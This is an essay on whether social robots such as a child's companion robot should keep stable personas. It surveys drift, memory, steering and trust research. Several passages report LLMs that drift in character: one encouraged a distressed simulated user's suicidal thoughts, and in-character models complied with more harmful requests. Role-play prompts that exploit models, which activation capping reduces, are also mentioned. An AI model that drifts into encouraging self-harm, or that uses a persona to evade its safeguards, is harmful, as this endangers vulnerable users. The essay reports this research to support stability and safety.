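# Whether social robots should present stable personas to the people they serve

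## What a robot persona is and what makes it stable

A social robot is a physical robot built to interact with people through speech, expression or gesture. Some greet travellers in airports, some keep older people company, and others, such as Miko 2, a small educational robot for children, are used in family homes. Miko 2 remembers names, recognises faces and, according to Digital Trends' *Meet Miko 2, an adorable robot for kids*, can start a conversation with "Hi Beth, how was your day?" If a girl called Beth hears that greeting every afternoon in the same voice, after a few months she will probably think of the robot as someone in particular. The manufacturer, Miko, would welcome this, since it describes its Miko Mini as a "cherished companion". The Manila Bulletin (2026) similarly introduced the Miko 3 as a child's "new best friend in learning".

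Designers have to decide how constant to keep such a character. Constancy may help Beth and her parents know what to expect from the machine, but may also lead Beth to believe false things about it.

Many robots raise no question about personas. Nyholm (2023), in *Social Robots and Society*, defines a robot in the usual way, as an embodied machine that senses its environment and acts on it to perform a task. This definition covers a Roomba vacuum cleaner. Paro, a robotic baby seal that responds soothingly to the people who handle it, is a social robot even though it looks nothing like a person.

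A robot's persona is the character it presents: its name, voice, manner, role and what it says about itself. Robot identity is a wider notion, covering whatever people take to be the same robot across meetings, bodies and updates. Designers control the persona but can only influence the identity, because part of it forms in users' minds. Jackson, Bejarano and colleagues go further in *Design, Performance, and Perception of Robot Identity*. They treat a robot's identity as a performance, which exists insofar as people perceive it and need not match the underlying software. For example, one program might control several robot bodies, each with its own name, that talk aloud to one another for the benefit of people nearby even though they exchange information by other means. Those people meet what seem to be several individuals, although the developer knows there is one system. Similarly, a single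 program could run the robots in every house on Beth's street, and Beth would still see the one in her house as her own distinct robot.

A stable persona stays recognisably the same over time in its cues, behaviour, memory and goals, even though the software behind it may change a good deal.

### Why people respond to machines socially

Anthropomorphism means attributing human qualities, such as feelings or intentions, to something that is not human. A child who thinks her teddy bear is sad is anthropomorphizing it. Nyholm treats this tendency as evolved and notes that people find social meaning even in the movements of geometric shapes. A robot with a name and a voice gives people many more human cues than moving shapes do.

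Researchers have also argued that people treat machines socially without holding any such belief. In the 1990s Clifford Nass and colleagues proposed that people apply social rules to computers automatically, an idea known as "computers are social actors", or CASA. *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers* (Heyselaar, 2023) describes their classic 1994 experiment on politeness. Thirty Stanford undergraduates worked through 20 facts about American culture on a desktop computer and then took a 12-question test. The computer marked the test and praised its own teaching. The students then rated the computer, ten of them on the same machine, ten on an identical machine in another room and ten on paper. People tend to be kinder about an interviewer who asks about himself than about one who is out of the room, and the students treated the computer the same way. Those who answered on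 the same machine gave it 5.6 on the study's index, against 4.5 from those who used the machine in the other room. The program had no face or voice and referred to itself as "this computer", never as "I". According to *Mobile Health Interventions*, a paper on relationship-building in health apps, the students later denied that they had been polite.

Heyselaar repeated the experiment in 2022 with 132 people and found no effect, with average scores of 5.7 on both the same machine and the other one. Nass's group had attributed the effect to brains that evolved when only living things behaved socially, so it should not have changed in thirty years. Heyselaar concludes that the effect occurs with new technology and fades as people get used to it, and expects it to fade for robots as it did for desktop computers.

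Heyselaar raises another explanation as a limitation, which is that people in 2022 may have assumed the two computers shared their data and so been polite to both. The scores fit this explanation fairly well, since both groups landed near the polite score of 1994 and well above the frank one, though raw scores from such different samples are hard to compare. If this explanation is right, what changed was people's idea of what counts as a separate listener, which is a question of identity. Either way, the null result makes the 1994 experiment poor evidence that everyone will always respond socially to machines, but a result from a faceless desktop does not show that Beth will treat a talking robot as an appliance.

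### Five ways for a persona to hold or fail

*Designing Artificial Identity* (Bransky, Sweetser and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest list of what makes up a coherent identity. Its Identity Design framework has twelve principles, drawn from the research literature and refined among fifteen co-authors. The five that concern the individual agent are the ones that bear on stability: recognisability, consistent behaviour, identity continuity, memory and persistent goals. Three more apply to groups. They are membership signalling (cues that the robot belongs to a team or community), social alignment (fitting that group's goals and norms) and role clarity (people know what the robot is for and where its competence ends). The other four apply to society. They are benevolence (the design does not deceive or manipulate users), artificiality (plain signs that the agent is not human), social justice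 (which includes not reinforcing stereotypes) and transparency about how the system works, how reliable it is and who controls it.

The five individual principles are worth distinguishing because a robot can satisfy some of them while failing others. For example, after a factory reset, Beth's parents type her name back in, and the next afternoon the robot greets her in the same voice and manner as before. But it then asks whether she has any brothers, which she told it in March, because the reset erased its memory of their past conversations.

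In *Persistent Memory in Repeated Child-Robot Conversations* (Leite, Pereira and Lehman, 2017), 67 children aged four to ten each had four conversations with PIPER, a robot torso controlled by a hidden operator. PIPER called every child by the character name on their tag. With some children it also referred back to earlier conversations, while with the others it started afresh each time. Older children showed more positive emotion with the robot that remembered, and younger children with the robot that did not. The conversations all took place within about an hour, so the experiment is weak evidence about a robot that a child has known for months. Still, it counts against assuming that every child wants a robot with a long memory.

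*Migratable AI* (Tejwani, Moreno and colleagues, 2020) separated memory from look and voice more cleanly, in a study of 72 adults. They talked to an Alexa device in a mock home, then to a Kuri robot that played a receptionist, then to a smart TV in a waiting room. The agents ran on speech software that predates today's language models, and the paper mentions no person secretly controlling them. For half the participants, the later devices kept the home agent's voice and its round, panda-like look. Independently of that, half had later devices that knew what they had told the home agent. Trust was significantly higher in the group where both carried over than in any of the other three. One participant who met the familiar voice without the memory complained that "it didn't feel that my agent was there". Another "no longer trusted Alexa" after an unfamiliar-looking receptionist turned out to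 know what they had told the home agent.

In a second *Migratable AI* paper, Tejwani, Katz and Breazeal (2020) ran emotion-reading software over video of the same 72 people and reported the most anger in the group where the agent's memory carried over but its look and voice did not. The statistics are doubtful, because the paper prints a p-value of 0.041 for anger across the four groups, while its test value of 3.157 on three degrees of freedom corresponds to about 0.37. The participants' own comments are better evidence, though they too come from conversations of about two minutes each.

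A robot's goals and behaviour can also change independently. Bransky and colleagues cite work in which a pet agent kept its needs and goals when it moved from one form to another, but pursued them differently in each, which weakened the sense that it was a single creature. Beth's robot might still help with her spelling but become brisk where it used to be patient. Or it might keep its patience, its voice and every memory of her, but start steering her towards paid games. This second change would be a failure of persistent goals, and probably the hardest failure for a child to notice, because everything she recognises the robot by would stay the same.

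Recognisability depends on the cues people use to tell one agent from another, such as name, voice, colours and style of movement. An update that gave Beth's robot a new voice would make it less recognisable without changing its memory or goals. The evidence is inconsistent on which cues matter most. Bransky and colleagues report one study in which personality did most to help people recognise an agent, and another in which many users failed to recognise a migrating pet even though it behaved consistently.

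The last ingredient is identity continuity, the sense that this is still the same robot after a change. Again, the other ingredients do not guarantee it. Users of a robot dinosaur with an on-screen counterpart thought the two were separate animals because of a delay in switching between them, even though goals and memory had carried over. Ru (2026), in *Identity Continuity in Long-Term Embodied AI Relationships*, extends the framework by looking at continuity from the user's side. In this account, continuity is a judgement the user makes after a change, based on evidence such as memory and behaviour, rather than another input alongside memory. This fits Beth's case, because a designer can build the robot's memory but Beth decides for herself whether it is still her robot.

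On Ru's account, some cues matter more to people than others, and how much each one matters depends on the relationship. Beth might not mind a new shell colour but be very upset to lose a joke that she and the robot repeat every evening. An agent can also change and remain the same one, as familiar people do when they age or learn something, if the user can see the change as a development of the agent they know. Suppose that the robot breaks and the company sends a replacement loaded with the old account, so that voice, manner, memory and goals carry over. Beth can take the swap into account only if somebody tells her, and she may then decide that this is a different robot. Ru offers a theory with testable predictions but no experiment, so how much each cue matters in practice is still a guess.

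Bransky and colleagues have not yet tested their framework in design work. They built it mainly from research on agents that move between bodies, and they concede that its fit to long-term social robots with a single body, such as Beth, remains to be established. Researchers who took part in *Why did My Robot Just Change Personality?* (2026), a study of robots whose speech comes from large language models, also questioned whether people can reliably perceive a stable personality in a robot's behaviour at all, especially when the cues are subtle.

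### Stable does not mean humanlike

How stable a robot's persona is does not depend on how lifelike it is. In *Artificial Intelligence Invades the Home … In Toys*, Eadicicco (2016) describes Cozmo, a toy robot from 2016, greeting a reporter by name "with a computerized chirp". A robot could chirp the same name every day for ten years and have a stable persona without ever sounding human. Bransky and colleagues give the example of a robot that, when asked how it is feeling, might reply, "Although I have no emotions, my systems are functioning as intended." If the robot gave that answer every day, its persona would be stable even though the answer is plainly artificial.

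Humanlike robots can have changeable personas. UBTech, a Chinese manufacturer, unveiled lifelike companion robots in July 2026 and envisions custom versions that recreate a particular person's face and voice (Mehrotra, 2026, *China's UBTech unveils eerily lifelike companion robots*). *PACE* (2026) presents a system that generates a new persona from a conversation and gives it to a robot with an animated face. One of the generated personas was Albert Einstein. Robots that aren't humanlike can change too. Banino (2026) reports in *The AI experts behind this adorable robot say it's not a pet* that the personality of the Familiar, a furry, animal-like prototype, develops as the owner's relationship with it deepens.

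Seaborn (2025), in *Social Identity in Human-Agent Interaction*, wants experts to act as "uncanny killjoys" who keep social machines unsettling enough that an average user can tell they are artificial. This remedy is meant to keep robots from passing for human, and it would still allow a very constant persona. People could also still become attached to the robot. Banino points out that people name their robot vacuum cleaners, decorate them and even mourn them when they stop working.

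### The dispute over constancy

Those who favour a constant persona argue that it makes a robot easier to understand and hold accountable. People need a settled idea of how a machine normally behaves to predict it or notice that something has gone wrong. Bransky and colleagues warn that inconsistent names, voices, behaviour or roles can confuse users, especially children, older adults and neurodivergent people, who may rely on stability to make sense of a social presence. A steady role also tells people what the robot is competent to do. If Beth's parents want to complain about something the robot told her, it helps that it has one name, one role and a history they can refer to. A constant persona works like consistent labelling on a machine's controls, and people can use it without thinking that the robot has feelings.

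Critics reply that a stable persona encourages people to believe the robot is a friend when it is not. Nyholm cites Robert and Linda Sparrow, who hold that a relationship is meaningful only if both parties can care about each other. Nyholm also cites Aimee van Wynsberghe, who holds that a robot's apparent reciprocity is a way of getting people to accept it, so the relationship is based on deception. Many social roboticists disagree and regard anthropomorphism as a useful tool. But the critics can point out that people recognise a friend by much the same features as those on the framework's list, such as a familiar voice, a steady manner and a memory of what they said last week. In the study by Tejwani and colleagues, one participant found that the agent remembered their nerves about a job interview and concluded, "That means it cares about me". This was a mistake, since the agent remembered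 only because the system had stored the answer and passed it from device to device.

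## How a robot's persona is produced and why it drifts

Much of a robot's persona is text that software stores and passes along. In older social robots, a person wrote nearly all of it. A writer might decide that the robot greets a child by name, asks about her day and answers "That sounds fun!" whenever it detects good news. A scripted persona hardly changes, because the same input always produces the same line, but people soon notice the repetition. In *Gaze-supported Large Language Model Framework for Bi-directional Human-Robot Interaction* (2025), people did a task with help from a robot that spoke and pointed at objects. One participant who used the scripted version complained that it "did only repeat what he said before".

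The other version in that study ran on a large language model (LLM), a program that is trained on text and composes each reply anew. Participants found its answers clear, but sometimes inappropriate and slow. Many current social robots also use LLMs to produce their speech. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 86 studies of LLM-driven robots in *How Do We Research Human-Robot Interaction*. They describe a move away from rigid software built for one task, though they judge the research largely exploratory. An LLM robot can answer a question that no writer foresaw, but nobody, including the manufacturer, knows exactly what it will say to Beth tomorrow.

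Designers can also mix the methods. *ELLA* (Antony, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes a storytelling robot for children aged four to six that ran without a hidden operator. An LLM wrote the stories and main questions in advance, and only the follow-up conversation was live. The researchers read all the prewritten stories and questions before ten children had the robot at home for eight days.

### One turn of conversation

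Suppose Beth comes home and tells her robot, "Biscuit got out again," meaning her hamster. The robot first has to determine whether she has finished speaking. ELLA does this by waiting for 1.5 seconds of silence, or half a second if a separate program classifies the child's turn as complete. Speech recognition software then turns the sound into text. If it transcribes the hamster's name as the food, "biscuit," every later step works from that mistake.

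Next the software assembles the text the model will read. An LLM keeps no memory between turns, so this text has to include whatever makes the robot specific to Beth. It begins with the standing prompt, which contains instructions that developers write in advance about the robot's role and manner. For the low-cost research robot described in *Botson* (2026), the rest of the text is the whole conversation so far.

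A robot that has known Beth for a year has to be more selective about which memories it uses. *ARIS* (Datta, Ke and colleagues, 2026) describes exactly how its system chooses memories for Pepper, a humanoid robot. The system identifies the speaker by her face, looks up her name and details such as her hobbies, and adds them to the standing prompt. It converts her sentence into a list of 1,536 numbers that represents its meaning, and finds the 20 stored messages whose numbers are closest. Each message pairs something the user said with the robot's reply. The system adds the messages just before and after each of these 20, for a total of 60, and then adds the 20 most recent. It removes duplicates, puts the messages in order of time, and passes them to the model. For Beth, these 80 or fewer messages would probably include Biscuit's last escape.

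The model then writes a reply. In ELLA, it also picks a facial expression and a gesture from a fixed library for each short utterance, and the robot performs them while speech software reads the words aloud. The movements are therefore the steadier part of the persona, because the model can choose an odd gesture but can't invent one.

All this takes time. *A Framework for Low-Latency, LLM-driven Multimodal Interaction on the Pepper Robot* (Studerus, Zhong and Vonschallen, 2026) cites response times of 3.84 to 8.96 seconds for recent LLM systems, while people accept one or two seconds. Converting speech to text also discards tone, so the model can't tell whether Beth is amused or in tears. The paper's framework instead sends the sound to a model that takes in speech and produces speech. This is faster, and the robot's intonation fits what it is saying, but developers have less control over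 the exact wording, which would be a drawback for a character with a catchphrase.

### What designers put in the prompt

Developers set most of a persona in the standing prompt. In *Why did My Robot Just Change Personality?*, Ashita Ashok and nine other researchers argue that developers should write these prompts more carefully than they usually do, and propose a template with eight components. They also checked which components appeared in the prompts of ten published LLM robots. The middle column below gives invented example instructions for Beth's robot.

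| Component | Possible instruction | Systems that had it |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | You are a patient, cheerful study companion. | 9 of 10 |
| Task | Help Beth practise her spelling. | 6 of 10 |
| Expectation and failure protocol | If you did not catch what she said, ask her to repeat it. | 5 of 10 |
| User adaptation | Use short sentences and familiar words. | 3 of 10 |
| Ethical red lines | Never ask her to keep a secret from her parents. | 3 of 10 |
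| Privacy | Do not store what she says about other children. | 2 of 10 |
| Capability boundary | You cannot move around or pick things up. | 0 of 10 |
| Transparency | Tell her that a computer program writes what you say. | 0 of 10 |

None of the prompts specified the limits of the robot's body, sensors or knowledge, or disclosed to users that an LLM was producing the words. Unless the prompt states those limits, an LLM may well offer to look for Biscuit under the sofa, as a helpful person would, even if the robot has no legs. The ten systems were a selected sample, and researchers may have told participants about the LLM in some other way. But a family at home has no researcher to explain this, so an omission that does little harm in a laboratory could mislead them.

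Ashok and colleagues discussed personas with 27 specialists at a workshop in 2025. The specialists doubted that people can pick up a stable personality from subtle cues. One group thought that only extreme personalities come across clearly, and gave the example of a neurotic Roomba. The specialists were also sceptical that LLMs can generate emotions in real time, and thought that no prompt could sustain an identity over months unless the robot remembered earlier meetings and their order. They said a robot should not hide what it is or take on the persona of a real person.

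The 27 specialists filled in the questionnaire as three groups, so it produced only three sets of answers, which is weak support for a general claim. If they are right about subtle cues, a designer who deliberates over whether the robot should be "warm" or "kind" is wasting effort, and Beth would be unlikely to notice if the robot's character slowly faded.

### How personas fade in long conversations

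Persona drift is unplanned change in a persona during a long conversation, across sessions or after a software update. In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) measured it over conversations of more than 100 rounds. They had seven LLMs play eight fictional characters, including the vampire Lestat and HAL 9000 from *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Some conversations were interviews about the character's life, and others were made up of ordinary requests, such as one for a shortbread recipe. Another LLM scored each reply for knowledge of the character's background, for style and for staying in character. A human rater who checked a sample of these scores mostly agreed with them.

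All three scores fell as the conversations went on, and they fell further when users made ordinary requests. Personality tests at intervals showed each character becoming more like the same model with no character. One benefit was that models in character, which were at first more willing to comply with harmful requests, refused more of them as the character wore off.

*Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) describes a likely cause of the drift: the standing prompt competes for the model's attention with everything said since. Li and colleagues suggested the same cause in 2024, after finding drift within eight rounds. A prompt of 500 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word) makes up half the text when the conversation is also 500 tokens long, and less than 1% when the conversation reaches 60,000. Attention does not follow length exactly, but the prompt's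 influence probably shrinks in the same direction. The models had not run out of room for their instructions, since the longest conversation came to about 110,000 tokens in a model with room for 262,000, and the other models also stayed within their limits.

Asking a model about itself may not reveal that its persona is fading. In *Stable Personas*, Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues (2026) instructed seven LLMs to play people with different degrees of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) and to talk with a neutral partner for 18 turns. Three times, the model filled in a symptom questionnaire about itself, while a panel of three of the seven LLMs rated the symptoms it showed in conversation. Both scales ran from 0 to 36. For the most severe persona, the self-description changed by 0.2 points between turn 6 and turn 18, while the panel's rating dropped by 3.5 points. The panel's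 rating dropped by 1.6 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and by 5.5 points for GPT 5.1.

The persona with few symptoms hardly changed. Most companies want a cheerful, helpful robot, which is close to how an LLM behaves by default, so that persona may not fade much. A grumpy persona, or one that talks like a pirate, would probably fade more.

A model can also behave normally after it has stopped identifying as its persona. Fraile Navarro (2026), in *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?*, investigated a software agent named Paul that suddenly began to refer to Paul as someone else. The cause was a programming fault. The software sent the standing prompt when a session began but left it out when the session resumed, although it kept the conversation history. Fraile Navarro reproduced the fault in 40 sessions, each with at least one automated status check before the user's message, and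 37 went wrong. None of the 20 sessions that included the prompt on every turn did. Contradicting the agent restored ordinary conversation in about a third of the failed sessions. But in a separate, larger experiment, Fraile Navarro asked 18 agents that had recovered in this way who was speaking, and only one answered as Paul, while the rest identified themselves as the underlying assistant, Claude. A company that wants to know whether its robot is still in character therefore has to question it as well as watch how it behaves.

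These experiments all used text, not robots. A robot's body, voice and gestures stay the same while its words drift, which might preserve the character or only hide the change. In *PACE*, people who met a persona on the humanoid robot Ameca rated its consistency and preferred it to a persona from a fixed prompt, but the test did not follow the persona over repeated meetings.

### When the robot runs out of memory

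A persona can fade even while the whole conversation still fits in the model's context window, the amount of text it can process at once. Over weeks, the window's size also becomes a limit. Suppose Beth and her robot exchange 6,000 tokens of talk a day, roughly half an hour of speech, and the window holds 128,000. If the standing prompt and the next reply need 2,000, the remaining 126,000 hold 21 days of talk. From day 22, the robot must summarise older conversations, retrieve only parts of them, or drop them. A window of a million tokens, which some models have, would hold about five and a half months of talk.

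The robot would become slow well before that. Datta and colleagues found that at 14,000 messages, a reply took more than ten seconds when the model was sent the entire history and less than four with their retrieval method. They made the long histories by copying short ones, so the test is good evidence about speed but poor evidence about whether a robot can find the right memory in a year of real conversation.

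Forgetting the oldest conversations is simplest, but by April the robot would have lost most of what Beth told it in early March. Summaries save space but are less accurate. *MistyPilot* (2026), which presents control software for the Misty robot, cites studies in which LLMs accumulated errors as they repeatedly summarised a dialogue. For example, "Beth was scared of the neighbour's dog" might become "Beth is scared of dogs" and later "Beth dislikes animals", and the robot might then stop asking about Biscuit.

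Retrieval keeps the original words but depends on the search finding them. If Beth says "I'm sad today", a search for similar messages will find those from other sad days and may miss last week's "Biscuit's cage is empty now". The software also has to know who is speaking. When Datta and colleagues had adults describe a partner to Pepper, the robot later recognised 7 of the 12 partners. The failures came from speech recognition errors in names.

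### When the company changes the model

A company can also replace the LLM overnight while the robot keeps its name, voice, prompt and stored memories. The change takes little work. Studerus and colleagues let users choose among models from four providers in a settings panel, and the software in *MistyPilot* can switch between a larger and a lighter LLM during use.

A new model will interpret the same prompt differently. In the ADHD experiments, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues gave the models the same descriptions of a person with moderate symptoms, and observers rated Claude Sonnet 4.5's performance at 10.0 out of 36 and GPT 5.1's at 18.6. Across the whole experiment, the assigned persona accounted for about 90% of the variation in observers' ratings and the choice of model for under 3%. The persona's share was bound to be large because the personas ranged from almost no symptoms to severe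 ones. Beth's robot has one fixed persona, so she would encounter the variation between models rather than between personas.

Replacement also discards the internal representations that the old model built up as it read the conversation. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) explains why a different model can't take these over, so the new one has to read the transcript and form its own. If the switch came halfway through a joke, the new model would have the opening words but not the punch line the old one was leading up to.

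It is unclear how readily people would notice. In *Diminishing Returns of Intelligence* (2026), 19 people talked with robot interfaces that ran on three sizes of the same LLM, and showed no significant overall preference for the largest. The group was small and the sessions were short, so the result is weak evidence about how someone who talks with a robot every day would respond.

Chatbot users report noticing when a persona changes. *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025) analyses a Reddit community for people with AI companions, whose members compare successive versions in detail. About 22% of their discussions of models concerned personality changes within a single version. Members may have imagined some of these changes. They had little means of checking because, as *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026) points out, users typically have no record of what a company has changed. Ru notes that some users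 experience major updates as the loss of a relationship. Yet according to *Mutual Wanting in Human–AI Interaction* (2025), researchers have paid little attention to keeping a persona consistent through updates.

### Ways to keep a persona steady

The simplest remedy is to send the model its persona again. When Fraile Navarro restored Paul's standing prompt in ten sessions that had lost it, the agent spoke as Paul in all ten. Repeating the persona helps less when it fades gradually. Leins and colleagues ran 1,200 conversations of 28 turns each in which four recent LLMs played students with ADHD. Repeating the full persona description at intervals reduced drift by 35 to 38%, and a two-sentence reminder reduced it by 22 to 27%.

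The researchers reduced drift by 87% by having a separate LLM monitor the conversation and write specific corrections, such as an instruction to lose track of the conversation more often. That figure probably overstates the benefit, because the monitor received the model's scores on the same 18 symptoms that the researchers used to measure drift. The character as a whole may have improved less.

External memory like ARIS's preserves what the robot knows, but a robot that learns from experience should presumably change a little. *Emergi-PersonaOS* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system meant to separate legitimate development from drift. It stores a character's lasting traits, goals and life story apart from its current state. If Beth shouts at her robot, the robot might be subdued for the evening while its lasting description remains "patient". When experience seems to justify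 a lasting change, the system drafts a revision, records the evidence, tests how the character would then behave and submits the draft for review. It can reject a draft, and it keeps a history of versions.

With such records, a company could tell Beth's parents when and why the robot stopped making jokes at bedtime. But Fu and colleagues demonstrated the system on dialogue from a television character, which is much tidier than conversation in a real family.

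Researchers also measure character inside the model. As an LLM processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. To find a "persona vector" for patience, for example, researchers average the activations from the model's patient answers and subtract the average from its impatient ones. The position of new activations along this vector indicates how patient the model is being. *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) applies this idea to the Big Five, the standard personality traits in psychology. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that such vectors stay informative through later stages of training. A company might therefore be able to use them to compare a model before and after an update.

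Developers can also steer a model towards a trait by adding a vector to its activations. Steering is less dependable than using vectors to measure traits. *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025) found that explicit personality instructions in the prompt consistently overrode steering. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (Zeng, Emami and Choi, 2026) examined 53 traits in two models and concluded that persona vectors are more useful for probing traits than for controlling them.

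The most developed attempt to control a persona, *The Assistant Axis* (2026), deals with an LLM's default character. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues recorded the activations of three LLMs as they played 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and subtracted the average across roles from the default assistant's activations. They then tracked the models along the resulting axis in simulated conversations. The models stayed near the assistant end when helping with code or writing, but moved away from it in therapy-like talk and in discussions of their own nature. In one conversation, a model that had drifted encouraged suicidal thoughts in a distressed simulated user.

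Their remedy, activation capping, sets a minimum position on the axis. If h is the model's activations at one layer, v is the axis (scaled to length 1) and τ is the minimum, the method replaces h with

h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

where ⟨h, v⟩ is the position of h along the axis. Suppose τ is 5. If the position is 7, the smaller of 2 and 0 is 0, and nothing changes. If the position is 3, the smaller of −2 and 0 is −2, so the method adds 2v and the position returns to 5. In two of the models, capping several layers in this way cut harmful responses to prompts that exploit role-play by nearly 60%, with no overall loss on four tests of ability.

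However, a cap that holds the model near the default assistant protects the wrong persona if the robot has a character of its own. Luz de Araujo and colleagues found that assigned characters faded into the default assistant, and the cap could speed that up. Beth's robot may drift both ways in one afternoon, towards the plain assistant while it helps with her spelling and away from it when she says she is lonely. *Faithful Persona Steering under Incongruity via Dual-Stream Refinement* (2026) proposes a training method that targets the assigned character instead. At each turn of a simulated dialogue, training pulls the model's internal persona state towards the answer the character would give and away from the wrong ones.

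Steering, capping and training of this kind require access to the model's internals. Developers whose robots use a commercial model over the internet, as the Pepper framework does, can usually adjust only the prompt and the memory.

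## Whether a consistent persona makes people trust a robot correctly

People find a robot easier to trust when they know what it will do. In *Designing Dynamic Robot Characters to Improve Robot-Human Communications*, Oechsner and Ullrich (2023) argue that a predictable system needs a personality, meaning consistent patterns of behaviour that users can learn and use to anticipate it. Suppose Beth's robot always pauses before it says it doesn't know something. After a few weeks, she knows what the pause means. Because she and her parents can anticipate the robot, they watch it less closely, and her parents are willing to let it test her spelling while they cook dinner.

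Each step is plausible, but the argument establishes less than it seems to, because a person can know how a robot will behave without knowing that it will help. Expecting help is central to trust in Lee and See's 2004 definition, which *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (2026) uses. It describes trust as the attitude that an agent will help someone achieve a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable.

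Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction*, give a measure of predictability for robot movement that makes the difference clear:

predictability = (1/N) · log p(ξ | g, s)

Here ξ is the path the robot takes in N steps, g is its goal, s is the situation, and p is the probability that an observer who knew the goal would have given to that path. Suppose a robot carries a glass of water to Beth's grandfather, Walter, who would have given each of its steps a probability of 90%. The score is log 0.9, or about −0.11. At 50% per step it would be −0.69, and a perfectly predictable robot would score 0. The formula doesn't measure whether the goal was good, so a robot that brought Walter the wrong pills by the same route every morning would score as well as one that brought the right pills. Pagliarani and colleagues therefore treat physical safety,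 and accurate expectations of what the robot can do, as separate requirements.

It is uncertain whether people trust a robot more when they can predict what it will do. *Predictive robot eyes enhance attentional guidance in cooperative human–robot interaction*, a 2025 experiment with about 40 people, tested eyes that signalled a robot's next action. The eyes helped direct people's attention, but people did not trust the robot more with them. Trust ratings also fell after a block of faultless trials and rose after the robot had failed, so the questionnaire may have measured something other than trust.

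### Calibrated trust

Calibrated trust is reliance on a robot that matches how reliable it is at the task in hand. A simple way to measure the mismatch is to subtract one rate from another:

excess reliance = reliance rate − reliability rate

The reliance rate is the share of the robot's answers that a person acts on without checking, and the reliability rate is the share that are right. The reliance rate minus the reliability rate is positive when the person overtrusts the robot and negative when they undertrust it.

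Suppose, with invented numbers, that Walter has his own robot that answers questions about his medicines. It is right 90% of the time about when to take them but only 60% of the time about whether two drugs interact. It has spoken to him in the same patient voice for a year, and he now acts on 95% of what it tells him about either subject. His excess reliance (95% minus the robot's accuracy) is 5 points for medication times and 35 points for drug interactions. If he follows wrong answers as readily as right ones, he acts on nine or ten wrong answers in every hundred about medication times and 38 in every hundred about interactions.

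The consistent persona did not cause those errors, but it gave Walter no reason to treat the two subjects differently. He can reasonably predict from the robot's steady manner how it will speak to him tomorrow, but he can learn almost nothing from that manner about whether the robot can identify which drugs are dangerous together.

The subtraction doesn't show whether Walter doubts the right answers. If he acted on a random 60% of the answers about interactions, his excess reliance would be zero, but he would still follow 24 wrong answers in every hundred. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) describes a stricter standard, under which trust is appropriate only if the system's trustworthiness causes it. Researchers typically test this by making a system more or less trustworthy and measuring whether people's reliance changes. Walter would fail this test, because his reliance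 stays at 95% when reliability drops from 90% to 60%.

A pleasant manner can also raise trust by itself. *Can Robots Earn Our Trust the Same Way Humans Do?* describes two experiments from 2021, one varying a robot's competence and the other its warmth. Greater competence and greater warmth each increased trust. A designer who wants Walter to trust the robot more can therefore make it better at its job or make it nicer, and making it nicer is usually cheaper.

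### Consistency and first impressions

The classic experiment on consistency, reported in *Consistency of personality in interactive characters* (Isbister and Nass, 2000), had people work with a character on a computer screen rather than a robot. The character's words and body posture could each be extroverted or introverted, and people preferred it when the two matched. *Does computer-synthesized speech manifest personality?* (Nass and Lee, 2001) extended the test to artificial voices on shopping websites. It varied the personality of the voice and, in a second experiment, that of the text as well, and again found that people preferred a match.

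These experiments are often relevant to robots run by large language models, whose words may be livelier than their gestures. But the experiments tested whether a character's cues matched at one moment, while a stable persona has to stay recognisable over months. They also measured mainly how people evaluated the character, so they don't show whether anyone relied on it too much.

Studies of first impressions address more directly how people's judgements of a robot change over time. In *The persistence of first impressions* (2021), 49 people played a geography game with a robot in three sessions, three to ten days apart. The robot's face looked human, mechanical or something in between. People's judgements of its competence settled fastest, while their sense of threat fluctuated most. According to *Would You Rely on an Eerie Agent?* (2025), a review that covers the study, an impression formed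 within the first two minutes and then remained stable.

If people judge a robot's competence first, the order of its tasks matters a good deal. Walter will probably ask his robot about medication times every day and about drug interactions a few times a year, so he will judge it almost entirely on the subject it handles well.

Other evidence suggests that first impressions can change. In *Affective and Conversational Predictors of Re-Engagement in Human-Robot Interactions* (2025), students found a humanoid robot more pleasant and less creepy after a single conversation. Deng, Mutlu and Matarić conclude in their review, *Embodiment in Socially Interactive Robots* (2019), that people adjust their expectations as they watch what a robot can do. If a robot looks able to lift things and then drops a heavy box, they expect less of it. But people can adjust this way only when they notice the failure,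 and Walter may never find out that an answer about two drugs was wrong.

Much of this research also does not measure whether people rely on the robot. Fischer, Kim and Hong (2023), in *The Effect of Trust and its Antecedents on Robot Acceptance*, surveyed 239 people online about the robot Pepper without requiring them to act on its advice. Favourable first impressions predicted trust, which in turn predicted an intention to use the robot.

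*Perception is Only Real When Shared*, a 2022 experiment, observed people's choices in a game. At the start, they could see a brick of the highest possible value, but a humanoid robot pointed to one hidden from them. In about 30% of cases, they chose the hidden brick over the visible one. This looks like overtrust, although some may only have been trying to be kind to the robot.

### How a good record leads to overtrust

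People can come to trust a machine too much even if it has little or no personality. In *The Development of Overtrust*, Ullrich, Butz and Diefenbach (2021) asked 110 people to imagine that they were on a 28-day safari while a robot fed their cat at home. The robot appeared only in videos. Each day people chose between an enjoyable jungle trip and a dull drive to a village where they could check on the cat. The robot worked perfectly for three weeks. Average trust rose from 5.0 to 7.8 on a 0–10 scale, and the average number of checks fell from 3.2 in the first week to 2.3 in the third. In the fourth week the robot failed on three consecutive days, and 64 of the 110 imaginary cats died.

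Before the trip, some participants had watched a video of the robot mishandling the food. Their trust started much lower than that of participants who saw it succeed, 3.5 against 6.5, but after a week of good results the averages were 6.8 and 7.6. Which video they saw made no significant difference to how often they checked. This makes it less likely that a warning on the first day would keep Walter careful a year later.

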